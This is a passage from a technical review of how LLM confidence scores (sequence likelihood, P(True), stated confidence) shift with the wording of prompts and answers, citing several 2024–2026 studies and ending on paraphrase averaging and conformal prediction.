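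The selection of answers also makes the robustness figures look better. Depending on the dataset, 64% to 88% of the instructions produced an answer equivalent to the first one, and the measure leaves out the rest. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that responses vary less across prompts when the model is more confident in the correct answer, so the included cases may be easier than average. The included answers can also differ slightly in wording, since they only have to be equivalent. The measure therefore doesn't isolate the prompt as strictly as forced decoding of a fixed answer.

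Rewording an answer can change its score more than changing its meaning does. In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.3 70B is asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The length-normalized likelihood is 0.59 for the correct "Concave lens", 0.82 for the equally correct "Concave", and 0.59 for the wrong answer "Convex".

Stated confidence has a similar weakness, although it doesn't use the answer's token probabilities. Kim and Kang gave models an answer to a TriviaQA question and asked only for the probability that it was correct. Models gave the dataset's standard form of the answer 0.114 more confidence on average than the first alternative form it lists, although both were correct. The correct answer got 0.074 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer when written in the standard form, but 0.019 less when written in the alternative form.

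### Asking whether the answer is true

In Xia and colleagues' tests, P(True) is on average about as robust as sequence likelihood, although it should depend less on the wording of the answer because the model judges the answer instead of reproducing it. In individual cases, P(True) can swing from one extreme to the other. Qwen2.5 14B correctly named the anode as the electrode where oxidation occurs under all ten instructions, but P(True) was 1.00 for five of them and 0.00 for the other five. Sequence likelihood stayed between 0.72 and 1.00.

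Meyer, Rossi and colleagues tested P(True) on fixed answers to 99 TriviaQA questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026). They had no access to token probabilities from DeepSeek Flash or Claude Sonnet 5, so they had each model write its P(True) as a number. They then repeated the test with a paraphrase, which asked for the chance that the answer was correct on a scale from 0 to 100, and a reversed question, which asked for the chance that it was incorrect. They subtracted the reversed score from 1.

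| Model | New wording | Average change | Answers that crossed a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed question | 0.043 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed question | 0.066 | 6.1% |

A system that showed only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would have changed its decision on four to nine of the 99 answers when only the wording changed. Some of this could be ordinary variation between runs, at least for Sonnet, which ran at its provider's default sampling temperature. Meyer and colleagues don't report what happens when they repeat the original question word for word.

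The effect on ranking is even less certain. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while the two new wordings lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. Sonnet made only eight errors, so each one accounts for an eighth of the AUROC. The largest drop, 0.050, could come from one wrong answer moving ahead of 40% of the correct ones.

### Choosing a prompt or averaging over several

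Kim and Kang recommend that a system deciding whether to show its own answer use the token probabilities from the prompt that produced that answer. The model has already computed them, so this requires no extra pass. The method doesn't suit a system that checks answers from elsewhere. When the confidence prompt and the answer-only instruction led a model to different answers, the answer generated in the "Guess:" slot scored 0.318 higher there, on average, than the other answer. A threshold chosen for a model's own answers would therefore reject too many answers from other sources.

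Another option is to average over several wordings of the question. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) train a small model on the language model's internal states and combine the small model's predictions across paraphrases. They use the result in *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of answers guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new questions to have comparable scores. If only the new questions are reworded, the paraphrases must meet an additional condition for it to hold.

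Averaging over paraphrases reduces the part of the distortion that varies between them. If a bare question lowers the score because it leaves the answer's format open, ten paraphrases of it will probably all lower the score too, and adding an instruction to give only the answer would help more.
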